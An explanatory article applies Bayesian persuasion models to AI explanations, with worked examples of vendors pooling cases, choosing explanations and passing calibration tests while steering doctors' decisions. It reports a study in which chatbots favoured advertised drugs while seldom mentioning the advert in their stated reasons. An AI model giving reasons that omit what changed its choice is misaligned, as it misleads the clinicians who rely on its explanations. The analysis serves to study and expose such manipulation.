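# Bayesian persuasion and information design models of AI explanations

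## Explanations as a way to change what someone believes and does

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of influence through evidence. A sender decides what evidence a receiver will see. The receiver knows this, draws the correct conclusions from the results, and then makes a decision that matters to both of them. The sender cannot pay the receiver or lie about the results, so choosing the evidence is the only means of influence. Economists call the wider study of such choices information design.

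An explanation from an AI system can fit this description. For example, a diagnostic program marks the part of an X-ray that points to disease, or a bank's software tells an applicant why they were refused, and someone acts on it. The provider supplies the system and chooses what its explanations disclose, and the user reads the explanation and decides what to do. If the two want the same thing, the provider has an incentive to show whatever helps the user most. The models become interesting when the provider prefers one decision regardless of the facts, perhaps because it wants more treatments, more sales or fewer complaints.

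### What users see, and who picks it

Some AI models need no separate explanation, since anyone can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom. Developers often prefer more complex models because those predict better. They then add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. Language models can also write reasons for their own answers. For a patient whom a diagnostic program has flagged, a doctor might get any of these:

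- an image with the suspicious region coloured in, or a report with the telling words highlighted
- a score for each input, for how far it pushed the prediction up or down (LIME and SHAP are two common methods)
- a counterfactual, that is, a change to the inputs that would have reversed the result, such as a lower reading on one blood test
- the most similar earlier patient, with the same diagnosis or the opposite one
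- a few sentences of written reasons
- a confidence label, such as "87%" or "strong evidence"

The provider also decides whether to show an explanation. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) treats that as a consequential design decision in itself, and warns that an explanation can deceive through wording that expresses more confidence than the output deserves, or through the way the interface presents it.

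A provider that has settled on one kind of explanation still has a lot of choice. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) show what ten counterfactual methods returned for one refused applicant in a dataset of Australian credit decisions. One method found no counterfactual. Another changed only the applicant's other investments, another only the bank account, and another all fourteen features, including sex and age. By switching methods, a provider could get any feature it liked into the explanation, and the explanation would still be technically correct.

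A provider can also change the settings of a single method, or rerun a method that has a random component until it produces a convenient explanation. Goethals and colleagues attribute the disagreement between methods partly to the fact that a complex model generally has no single "true internal reason" for its decision, so the methods have nothing definite to agree on. The variety can be useful when a company's own engineers are debugging a model, but it becomes a problem when the person who picks the explanation and the person who reads it want different things.

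### Why a provider might want something other than accuracy

Goethals and colleagues give hypothetical examples of what a provider might want to achieve through its explanations. A bank that discriminates could limit its liability by citing income rather than demographic group when it explains refusals to applicants. A political organisation could highlight the factors that suit its views on immigration. A hospital could favour explanations that lead to more expensive treatment, and an insurer ones that lead to cheaper treatment. A platform could give each group of users the explanations they will enjoy, so that they keep using it.

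Medicine supplies a real case, although it concerns an alert and not an explanation. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold electronic health records software, admitted to taking kickbacks from a major opioid company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, a 2020 press release, the vendor asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. The department also alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind such alerts, the criteria that triggered them and sometimes their wording. Practice Fusion settled those civil claims with no finding of liability. If the claims are true, the drug companies paid to influence which doctors would see which message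 about which patients.

The makers of current AI tools can face a similar incentive. OpenEvidence, which helps US doctors search the medical literature, is free for them to use, and the research firm Sacra reports that it makes its money from pharmaceutical and medical-device advertising. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December that hospitals can now build it into their record systems for free. According to Gizmodo, most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they click through to its sources only when a result is unexpected. Advertisers are therefore funding a tool whose sources most of these doctors seldom check, though this is not evidence that advertisers influence its answers.

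*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models the same 33 clinical cases, with or without a clearly labelled drug advert just before the case. The models picked the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advert and 35% without it. When they answered in free text, they mentioned the advert only 29.9% of the time. A French summary of the study, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), adds that justifications for the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advert's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers. The effect was more than 20 points for the three Gemini models, while the three most advanced Claude models in the test showed no clear effect.

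The advert mostly shifted answers among acceptable treatments, and the study did not examine whether any doctor prescribed differently. Still, the written reasons could be medically sound and omit the advert that had changed the choice.

### A vendor, a doctor and one patient in three

A small numerical example illustrates the theory. A vendor supplies a hospital with a diagnostic aid. One in three patients is ill. The doctor treats a patient when illness is at least 50% likely, and the vendor gains from each treatment, whether or not the patient needs it. Suppose also that the aid can always tell who is ill, while the doctor has only its explanation to go on. Assuming perfect detection is less restrictive than it seems because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the unknown fact can be defined as the best information the sender could possibly produce. The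 sender, here the vendor, then chooses how much of that information to obscure.

The *state* is what the doctor wants to know, here whether the patient is ill. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to illness before she sees the explanation (1/3), and her *posterior* is the probability she gives to it afterwards. Her *action threshold* is the lowest posterior at which she does what the vendor wants. It is 1/2 here, which means that she minds treating a healthy patient exactly as much as leaving an ill one untreated. The vendor's *explanation policy* is the rule for which explanation appears in which state. The rule can involve chance, so patients in the same state can get different explanations.

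Under one such policy, a panel headed "strong evidence" appears for every ill patient and a quarter of the healthy ones, and a panel headed "no strong evidence" appears for the other healthy patients. That quarter might be people whose scans contain a feature that often occurs with the illness. Their panel displays that feature and omits the findings that ruled the illness out.

The doctor gets from her prior to her posterior by Bayes' rule. She takes the probability that a patient is ill and gets the "strong evidence" panel, and divides it by the probability that a patient gets that panel at all:

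P(ill | "strong evidence") = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of twelve patients, four are ill and eight are healthy. The panel appears for all four ill patients and two of the healthy ones, so four of the six patients with a panel are ill.

Two thirds is above the threshold, so the doctor treats. When she sees the other panel, she knows that the patient is healthy and doesn't treat. Her reasoning is correct in both cases. She knows that the vendor *pools* some healthy patients with the ill ones, meaning that it gives them the same explanation, and she allows for this by taking "strong evidence" to mean a two-in-three chance of illness.

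Two useful comparisons for this policy are no explanation and full disclosure, which gives the doctor all the relevant information the aid has.

| Explanation policy | Share of patients treated | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 2/3 |
| "Strong evidence" for all the ill and a quarter of the healthy | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Full disclosure | 1/3 | 1 |

The doctor decides better with the vendor's explanation than with none, and the vendor sells more treatments than it would by disclosing everything. The vendor might sell even more with another policy, depending on how many healthy patients it can pool with the ill before the doctor stops treating.

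### Faithful, helpful and persuasive

The last two columns of the table measure whether an explanation improves decisions (the share of right decisions) and whether it changes them (the share of patients treated). Much research on AI explanations instead examines whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

A faithful explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and tries to predict its answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should improve the observer's predictions. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of existing tests that alter a language model's input. They note that removing a comma can change the output, and that a model may ignore the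 input altogether and answer from what it learned in training. The comma problem seems to affect the prediction test too, because that test depends on a clear way to decide which questions are similar enough to compare.

Even if somebody settled that dispute and faithfulness became easy to check, selection would remain a problem. The refused applicant who hears about income but not about demographic group may well have received a true statement about the model.

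Whether an explanation is helpful depends on the decisions people make with it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value information by how much it can raise a decision-maker's expected payoff. If the doctor scores one point for each right decision, the vendor's explanation raises her expected score per patient from 2/3 to 5/6, so it is worth 1/6 of a point to her. Full disclosure would be worth 1/3.

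Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the case's features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation method uses only those same features and that prediction. Real people can still gain, since they don't extract all the information in a radiograph. The doctor in the example gains simply because the aid has information that she doesn't. Persuasion models mostly cover cases like hers, where the provider has information and decides how much of it to share.

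A persuasive explanation changes what the user does in the direction the provider wants. Persuasiveness is close to what researchers call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems or how well it matches human reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues, with good reason, for evaluating plausibility and faithfulness separately. A model can give a faithful account of how it reached a wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

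Explanations may influence people more reliably than they help them. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) cites user studies in which merely adding an explanation could raise trust and the sense of being treated fairly. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant improvement in decision quality when people got explanations along with AI advice. These results come from different experiments, and trusting a system is not the same as acting on its advice, so the contrast is only suggestive.

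Persuasion models assume that the provider of an explanation wants to influence the user's decision. Researchers use these models to find the explanation policy that does this best, then compare the outcome with what would have helped the user.

### Where the models come from

Economists have three main families of models for this kind of communication, which differ in what stops the sender from saying whatever suits it. In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982, the sender can send any message without penalty, whatever it knows. In the disclosure models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, the sender has to tell the truth but can leave things out. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender commits in advance to how it will produce the evidence, and the receiver sees both that choice and the undistorted result.

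Kamenica and Gentzkow open with the example of a prosecutor who must by law report everything an investigation finds, but who decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. They show that he can raise the conviction rate even before a rational judge who knows exactly what he is doing, because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's posteriors average out to her prior. The doctor's posteriors also meet this requirement, since they are 2/3 for half of her patients and 0 for the other half, which averages to her prior of 1/3. Within that limit, the sender can spread the receiver's beliefs however it likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had already used very similar methods to study repeated games.

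Later papers apply the model to AI. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) applies it to recourse, the advice that a lender, for example, gives to applicants its algorithm has rejected. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies it to the choice of which features of a case to point out to a human decision-maker. The recourse model assumes that applicants know the lender's explanation policy and believe the lender will stick to it. This is a strong assumption to make about someone who has just been refused a loan, and where it fails, cheap talk or disclosure models may describe the situation better.

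## The best explanation policy for a provider who wants its advice followed

When the vendor showed "strong evidence" for all the ill patients and a quarter of the healthy ones, the doctor treated half of her patients. The vendor can do better than that. Assume that it can fix its explanation policy in advance, that the doctor knows the policy, and that she treats when she is exactly undecided. If the panel appears for all the ill and for a share x of the healthy, then her posterior on seeing it is

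P(ill | "strong evidence") = (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × x)

This falls as x rises and reaches her threshold of 1/2 at x = 1/2. So the vendor's best policy is to show the panel for all ill patients and half of the healthy ones. Among twelve patients, the panel appears for four ill and four healthy ones. The doctor treats all eight, which is 2/3 of her patients, compared with 1/3 under full disclosure.

No other policy gets her to treat more patients. Her posteriors must average to her prior of 1/3, and she treats a patient only if her posterior is at least 1/2. If she treated more than 2/3 of her patients, the average would exceed 1/3.

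She is now wrong about one patient in three, the four healthy people she treats. Without the tool she would treat nobody and be wrong about the four ill people, also one in three. Since she minds both mistakes equally, the tool is worth nothing to her. The patients might see it differently because every ill person now gets treatment, and for the same reason the vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool never misses a case.

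Kamenica and Gentzkow use slightly different numbers in their prosecutor example, where the judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) use a prior of 1/3 and have the prosecutor claim guilt for just under half of the innocent defendants. The judge then strictly prefers to convict, so if the judge is perfectly rational, the prosecutor can drop the assumption that an indifferent judge convicts and lose almost no convictions. Dughmi and Xu also point out that a prosecutor who always claimed guilt would win no convictions, because the claim would carry no information.

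Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of these solutions hold much more widely. First, when the user takes the action that the provider likes least, she is certain that it's the right one. If some ill patients didn't get the panel, the vendor could include them, which would increase both the number of panels and the doctor's confidence. Second, when the user does what the provider wants, she is typically only just willing to. If she were more confident than she needed to be, the vendor could include more healthy patients.

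The first feature makes this kind of persuasion hard to notice. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who frankly tells some customers not to buy, which makes him credible enough that the others are just willing to pay. Similarly, a doctor may notice that her tool often advises against treatment and is always right when it does. The vendor's best policy produces exactly this pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence that the vendor is neutral.

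### Recommendations that the user is willing to follow

The preceding analysis does not depend on how the panels are worded. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a provider can achieve with a set of explanations, it can also achieve with bare recommendations, one for each action. For example, the provider can show the word "treat" in place of every explanation after which the doctor would treat. Treating was her best choice after each of those explanations, so it is still her best choice when she knows only that one of them would have appeared.

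The recommendations do have to satisfy an *obedience constraint*: following each one must be the user's best choice, given what it reveals. For a doctor with a threshold of 1/2, the constraint on "treat" is

P(ill and "treat") ≥ P(healthy and "treat")

and the constraint on "don't treat" is the same with the inequality reversed. The vendor's best policy meets the first constraint with nothing to spare, at 1/3 on each side. Obedience is a weak guarantee for the user. It means that she can't do better by ignoring the recommendation, which is a long way from getting all the help the tool could give.

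These constraints are linear in the policy's probabilities. Dughmi and Xu note that a provider can therefore find its best policy by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, with one variable for each combination of state and action. The computation can become very large when there are many actions with separate unknown payoffs.

They also give an example in which the sender is the more far-sighted party. An investor must pick one of two stocks and cares only about short-term returns, while the adviser cares about long-term returns. Each stock is equally likely to be one of three types:

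| Type of stock | Short-term return | Long-term return |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | slightly above 1 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 0 |

The expected long-term return is 1/3 with no information, and also 1/3 with full information, because the investor then chooses the "high" stocks. The adviser does best by recommending the moderate stock whenever exactly one of the two is moderate, and otherwise picking at random. The investor has a slight reason to follow this advice, since a moderate stock returns a little more than the average of a low and a high one, and the long-term return rises to 5/9. Whether pooling exploits someone therefore depends on what the provider wants.

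### The best spread of beliefs

Kamenica and Gentzkow's central theorem covers any number of states and actions. The provider can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, so it can search through those spreads instead of through possible explanations. It can choose the spread with the highest average payoff and work backwards to a policy that produces it.

With two states, you can do this on paper by plotting the provider's payoff against the user's posterior. For the vendor, the graph is flat at 0 up to a posterior of 1/2, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph from one end to the other traces the *concave closure* of the payoff, which is the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. Its height at the prior is the most the provider can get.

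This works because a policy with two possible posteriors gives the provider a weighted average of two points on the graph, which lies on the straight line between them. The vendor's string rises in a straight line from a height of 0 at posterior 0 to 1 at posterior 1/2, then stays flat. At the prior of 1/3, its height is 2/3. The vendor should aim for posteriors of 0 and 1/2, the two ends of the sloping part.

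The graph and string also show when silence or full disclosure is best. If the graph touches the string at the prior, the provider can't improve on silence. This happens whenever the prior is 1/2 or more, because the doctor then treats without being told anything. It also happens at every prior if the graph is concave (bows upwards). If the graph is convex (sags in the middle), the string runs straight from one end to the other and full disclosure is best. Full disclosure is also best when the doctor treats only if she is certain, because nothing less will persuade her to treat.

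In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician wants to set a policy at the socially ideal level, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a lobbyist can pay for a study of what that level is. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the ideal level and some fixed extreme above 1. The lobbyist's best choice is a fully revealing study if the ideal level has more than half of the weight, and no study if it has less than half. The choice depends on how strongly the lobbyist wants the policy to respond to the facts, not on how extreme the fixed target is.

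The lobbyist never chooses a partially revealing study, because the politician adjusts her policy smoothly as her estimate changes. Partial disclosure benefits the vendor because the doctor has to decide yes or no, so her decision switches abruptly when her estimate crosses a threshold.

### Doubtful cases pooled with clear ones

Diagnostic tools usually output a probability of illness rather than a certain diagnosis. Suppose the treatment now has worse side effects, so the doctor treats only when this probability is at least 0.7, and the tool's probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tool's probability for a patient, q, can serve as the state because it is the best information anyone has.

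Under full disclosure, the doctor sees q and treats the 30% of patients whose q is at least 0.7. Without the tool, she knows only the average q, 0.5, and treats nobody.

A vendor that always wants treatment needs a message that stands for an average probability of 0.7. It should start with the clearest cases and work downwards until the average has fallen that far:

average of q between c and 1 = (c + 1)/2 = 0.7, so c = 0.4

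Every patient above 0.4 gets the same message, and the doctor treats all of them, which is 60% of her patients. She would not have treated a patient at 0.45 if she had seen the number, but that patient gets the same message as one at 0.99. The clear cases raise the group's average enough to reach her threshold for treatment. The vendor can reveal the exact figures for patients below 0.4, because she won't treat them anyway.

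*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the commercial version, in which a platform gives the same quality badge to every sufficiently good product and grades the rest individually. Economists call this a censorship policy. It appeals to platforms because it reduces a complicated disclosure problem to choosing one cut-off.

To measure what the doctor gets out of it, let the value of treating a patient be q − 0.7, compared with leaving the patient alone. Treating someone who is certainly ill is then worth 0.3, and treating someone who is certainly healthy costs 0.7. Her average gain per patient from the tool is

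full disclosure: ∫ from 0.7 to 1 of (q − 0.7) dq = 0.3²/2 = 0.045

everything above 0.4 pooled: ∫ from 0.4 to 1 of (q − 0.7) dq = 0.3²/2 − 0.3²/2 = 0

The good that she does by treating patients above 0.7 exactly cancels the harm of treating those between 0.4 and 0.7.

### How much a conflict of interest costs the user

Most vendors care whether patients need treatment. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, solve the case of a sender who wants the receiver to act but also gives some weight to the receiver's welfare. If the vendor values each treatment at 1 and gives the doctor's payoff a weight of w, a treatment is worth 1 + w(q − 0.7) to it, so it wants every patient with q above 0.7 − 1/w to be treated. The vendor uses that threshold if the doctor will follow it, and otherwise uses the lowest threshold she will follow, which is 0.4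 in this example.

For a vendor that would itself treat from a probability of x, where x is between 0.4 and 0.7, the doctor's gain is

∫ from x to 1 of (q − 0.7) dq = 0.045 − (0.7 − x)²/2

| Vendor would treat from | Weight on the doctor's payoff | Patients treated | Doctor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no conflict) | unlimited | 30% | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40% | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 0.025 |
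| 0.4 | 3.3 | 60% | 0 |
| below 0.4 | under 3.3 | 60% | 0 |

The doctor's loss grows with the square of the gap between the two thresholds. With a gap of 0.1, she loses a ninth of the benefit the tool could have given her. With a gap of 0.2 she loses four ninths, and with a gap of 0.3 she loses all of it. A small gap does little harm because the extra patients are ones she was nearly undecided about. A gap wider than 0.3 can't increase her loss, because she would stop following the advice. A rational user is never worse off with the tool than without it. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion does systematically harm people, limited rationality may be the reason.

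The table varies the vendor and keeps the doctor fixed. Changing the doctor can have the opposite effect. If her threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.5, her interests are closer to those of a vendor that always wants treatment, but the vendor can get every patient treated by saying nothing. If her threshold rises to 0.9, the vendor has to reveal every probability up to 0.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that closer interests can make the best policy either more or less informative. So it is good advice to find a provider whose interests are closer to yours, but not to become easier to convince.

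### Persuasion that passes a calibration test

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it reports. Unfortunately, the vendor's policy passes this natural test for a tool that reports probabilities. If the vendor labels its pooled message "70%", then 70% of the patients with that label are ill.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives an example in which a calibration test rules out exaggerated forecasts but allows vague ones. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so an honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, the honest forecaster passes the test. Another who forecasts only 60% or 40% also passes, because it rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two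 of the five with a 40% forecast. A third who forecasts 100% and 0% fails.

Jain and Perchet then prove that, in the long run, a calibrated forecaster can produce exactly the forecasts obtained by grouping honest forecasts and announcing each group's average. A sender in Bayesian persuasion has the same options. If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, and users take forecasts at face value while the forecaster is passing, an informed forecaster's highest possible payoff is the full persuasion payoff. The result holds for events that follow a stable random pattern over time.

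In one application, a financial platform knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site looking for more information. For suitable values of those two benefits, the platform does best by announcing only 15% or 85%. It announces 15% when the chance is 5% and 85% when the chance is 95%, except on one day in nine, chosen at random, when it swaps the two. The announced forecasts are still perfectly calibrated.

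Overall accuracy scores may not reveal much either. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), so lower is better. In the diagnostic example with everything above 0.4 pooled, the scores work out as follows:

| What the doctor sees | Brier score | Doctor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average, 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Exact figures below 0.4, "70%" for the rest | 0.185 | 0 |
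| Exact figures for everyone | 0.167 | 0.045 |

By this measure, the vendor's policy achieves 78% of the improvement from full disclosure. But the doctor gains nothing from it, because the policy leaves out detail only in the range where that detail would have changed her decision.

A milder conflict is even harder to detect. A vendor that wants patients treated from 0.6 upward could achieve this by merging only the cases between 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7, and reporting the exact figure for everyone else.

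The policy can be detected by the loss of detail around the threshold, using either of two checks that have little to do with calibration. Someone with the tool's original scores could check whether patients with the same label had very different scores, and whether the doctor would have treated them differently if she had known the scores. Someone without those scores might still be able to use an independent test to sort the "70%" patients into more likely and less likely cases.

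### Pooling profitable options with useful ones

The vendor has so far earned the same amount from every treatment, but providers often earn more from some options than from others. In *Optimal Information Disclosure*, Rayo and Segal (2010) study a sender whose "prospects" differ in how profitable they are to the sender and how relevant they are to the receiver. They find that the sender usually does best with partial disclosure, pooling profitable but less relevant prospects ("switches") with relevant but less profitable ones ("baits").

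In their 2009 draft, Rayo and Segal assume that the user's opportunity cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If values are on the same scale, the chance that she accepts a suggestion equals its expected value to her. The sender's expected profit from a message is then the average profit from the suggestions that carry it times their average value to the user.

For example, a shopping assistant might suggest one of two products, each half of the time. The first earns the assistant 1 and is worth 0.8 to the user, and the second earns it 3 and is worth 0.4. With separate descriptions, the assistant earns (1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4)/2 = 1.0 per suggestion. If it labels both products "top match", it earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, but the user's average gain falls from 0.20 to 0.18.

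With separate descriptions, the user accepts the better product 80% of the time and the more profitable one 40% of the time, and with the common label she accepts each 60% of the time. She accepts 60% of suggestions overall in both cases, so someone who monitored only the overall acceptance rate would see no change.

For two prospects with probabilities p₁ and p₂, profits π₁ and π₂, and values v₁ and v₂, the sender's gain from pooling is

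−[p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)] × (π₁ − π₂) × (v₁ − v₂)

Pooling two prospects is profitable only if one earns the provider more and the other is more valuable to users. When one prospect is better on both counts, pooling them loses money. A provider that earned the same from every prospect would therefore have no reason to pool in this model. In the draft, the provider also reveals more when it gives more weight to users' welfare. If it can charge or subsidise users each time they accept, and sets those payments optimally, full disclosure becomes its best policy, which suggests that hiding information is partly a substitute for setting prices.

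### Providers that know less about their users

The vendor's calculation relied on knowing the doctor's prior and her threshold. No vendor knows either exactly, and the best policy can fail if the vendor guesses wrong. Suppose the vendor shows the panel for half of the healthy patients, but the doctor thinks that 30% of her patients are ill, not a third. Seeing the panel then raises her estimate that a patient is ill only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46, which is below her threshold, so she treats nobody. Showing the panel for only a quarter of the healthy patients would still persuade any doctor with the same threshold whose prior is at least 0.2. A cautious vendor might accept fewer treatments in exchange for that margin.

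The doctor's opinion may differ because of something she has noticed herself. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the provider can then average over everything she might know and apply the same method to the resulting, smoother payoff curve. The doctor need no longer be exactly undecided when she acts. Guo and Shmaya find that when the receiver has private information about the state, the best policy gets each type of receiver to accept over an interval of states. These intervals are nested, so more optimistic types accept in every state where less optimistic types do, and in others too.

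That reply covers people who started from the same prior and then learned different things, but not a vendor and a doctor who disagree about how common an illness is. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a shared prior natural when the unknown is how well a product suits a particular buyer rather than how good the product is overall. By that reasoning, a shared prior is a safer assumption about an individual patient than about the quality of a new AI tool.

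Users may also make mistakes. In Feng and colleagues' model, people are more likely to choose an option the better it looks, but they choose inconsistently, and someone who is undecided acts only half of the time. A policy designed for perfectly rational users can then get the provider as little as 50% of what it could get if it knew how error-prone they were. A censorship policy designed to work at any error rate always gets at least 89.96% of that amount. It requires the provider to put the badge on no more cases than before, so users learn at least as much.

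Uncertainty about thresholds can also protect users. If doctors' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of doctors who treat at any posterior would equal that posterior. Since posteriors average to the prior, the vendor would sell the same number of treatments whatever it disclosed, so it would have no reason to hide anything.

In practice the provider would probably know more than that. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* considers a sender who plans for the worst case, knowing only the average and range of the thresholds. Kolotilin and colleagues assume that the sender knows how the thresholds are distributed. If the distribution is log-concave, as the uniform and normal distributions are, they find that the sender does best to pool everything above a cut-off and reveal the rest.

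For example, suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 and the vendor has to use one policy for all doctors. Its best policy is to pool everything above 0.6. The pooled cases average 0.8, so even the strictest doctor acts on the message, and doctors treat 40% of patients. If the vendor had known that every threshold was exactly 0.7, doctors would have treated 60% of patients and gained nothing from the tool. When thresholds vary, a doctor with a threshold of 0.7 gains 0.040, and only the strictest doctors, at 0.8, gain nothing. A more pessimistic vendor, like the worst-case planner in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021), would not rely on the thresholds being evenly spread.

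Kolotilin and colleagues prove that asking doctors how cautious they are and tailoring explanations to their answers gains the vendor nothing over a single policy for everyone, because doctors will give whichever answer gets them the most useful information. The proof requires that doctors choose between two actions and that payoffs are linear in the state, and they show that the result can fail without those conditions.

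It also requires that the vendor can learn a doctor's threshold only by asking her. A vendor that could infer each doctor's threshold from her past decisions could set a separate cut-off for her. In the example, that would raise the share of patients treated back to 60% on average and return every doctor's gain to zero.

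## Why a recommendation without reasons can persuade more

So far the doctor has had only the vendor's explanation to go on. In practice she has usually examined the patient and reached her own diagnosis, so the tool changes her decision only if she gives way when they disagree. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that she can give way more readily when the tool doesn't show its reasons, even if she reasons perfectly. The latest version is titled *Attribution and Persuasion*.

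### Two ways to disagree

Each case in the model has two features, only one of which is critical to the right decision. An expert needs *attention* skill to notice what is there and *comprehension* skill to tell which feature is critical. The AI has its own level of each skill.

For a patient, the two features might be a shadow on a scan and a raised value in a blood test. Suppose the patient is ill if the critical feature is abnormal. The doctor believes that the scan is critical, sees no shadow on it and decides against treatment. The AI recommends treatment. There are two possible reasons:

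- There is a shadow, and the doctor overlooked it. This is an *attention difference*.
- There is no shadow, and the doctor and the AI have both registered the raised blood value, but the AI treats the blood test as critical. This is a *comprehension difference*.

Li and colleagues call an AI interpretable if the expert sees its signals as well as its recommendation. The doctor would therefore see which kind of disagreement she is facing if the AI were interpretable, but otherwise she would see only the recommendation to treat.

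Li and colleagues describe attention differences as objective and comprehension differences as subjective. When the AI and the doctor differ in attention, the AI complements her, because she can combine what it detected with what she knows. When they differ in comprehension, it substitutes for her, because she has to choose between its weighting of the evidence and her own.

### When the doctor can see the reason

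An attention difference, where the AI points to a shadow the doctor missed, always persuades her. The model assumes that the AI can overlook a shadow but can't invent one, so she accepts that the shadow exists. She already believes that a shadow calls for treatment, so she can change her decision without revising her understanding of the disease.

A comprehension difference gives her no new facts about the patient. All she learns is that the AI disagrees with her about which feature matters, and how much this should move her depends on which of them is more often right. Here is a simplified calculation. Suppose that she picks the critical feature correctly with probability c and the AI does so with probability a, that their errors are independent, and that each feature was equally likely to be critical at the outset. If they disagree, then exactly one of them is right, and

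P(the AI is right | they disagree) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c]

This is above 1/2 only when a is greater than c. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a doctor who is right 70% of the time should think it 63% likely that the AI has the better reading, while a doctor who is right 90% of the time should think it only 31% likely. If both have an action threshold of 1/2, only the first should defer to the AI. Comprehension differences therefore persuade only experts below a certain level of skill, which in this calculation is the AI's own.

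The most capable users thus overrule an interpretable AI whenever it shows them that the disagreement is about interpretation.

### When she has to guess the reason

If the AI only recommends treatment, the doctor has to work out why it disagrees with her. She might have missed something, or the AI might be weighing the evidence in a way she would reject. Her posterior is then the average of the two posteriors she would have if she knew the reason, weighted by how likely each reason is (the *averaging effect*).

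Some invented numbers show how it can persuade her. Suppose that she would put the probability of illness at 0.8 if she knew she was facing an attention difference and at 0.4 if she knew she was facing a comprehension difference, and that she treats at 0.5 or above. If she gives attention a weight of w, she follows an unexplained recommendation when

0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) ≥ 0.5, which means w ≥ 1/4

So if she thinks it at least 25% likely that she overlooked something, she will follow the AI in every such disagreement, including those in which she would have overruled it if she had seen its reasons. The vendor used the same kind of pooling to get healthy patients treated along with ill ones.

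The *attribution effect* depends on how the doctor views her own skills. If she often overlooks abnormalities, she has good reason to blame a disagreement with the AI on her own inattention. An attentive doctor is more likely to conclude that the AI is reading the same evidence differently. Li and colleagues find that the persuasive advantage of uninterpretable AI is stronger for doctors who are poor at detecting abnormalities.

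Comprehension skill also affects the weight, in two opposing ways. In the calculation above, the doctor who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the AI about the critical feature in 26% of cases, and the one who is right 70% of the time does so in 38%. Because such disagreements are rarer for the better doctor, when the AI contradicts her she has more reason to suspect that she missed something. But she also gives the AI less credit if the disagreement turns out to be about comprehension.

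The next table compares two doctors, again with invented numbers. It covers only patients whom the AI recommends treating and the doctor had decided not to treat. Both doctors have 20 comprehension differences with the AI. The first doctor also has 10 attention differences, and the second, who is more observant, has 5.

| Doctor | Reasons | Posterior | Recommendations followed | Right decisions |
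|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less observant | shown | 0.8 or 0.4 | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Less observant | hidden | 0.53 | 30 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| More observant | shown | 0.8 or 0.4 | 5 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| More observant | hidden | 0.48 | 0 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

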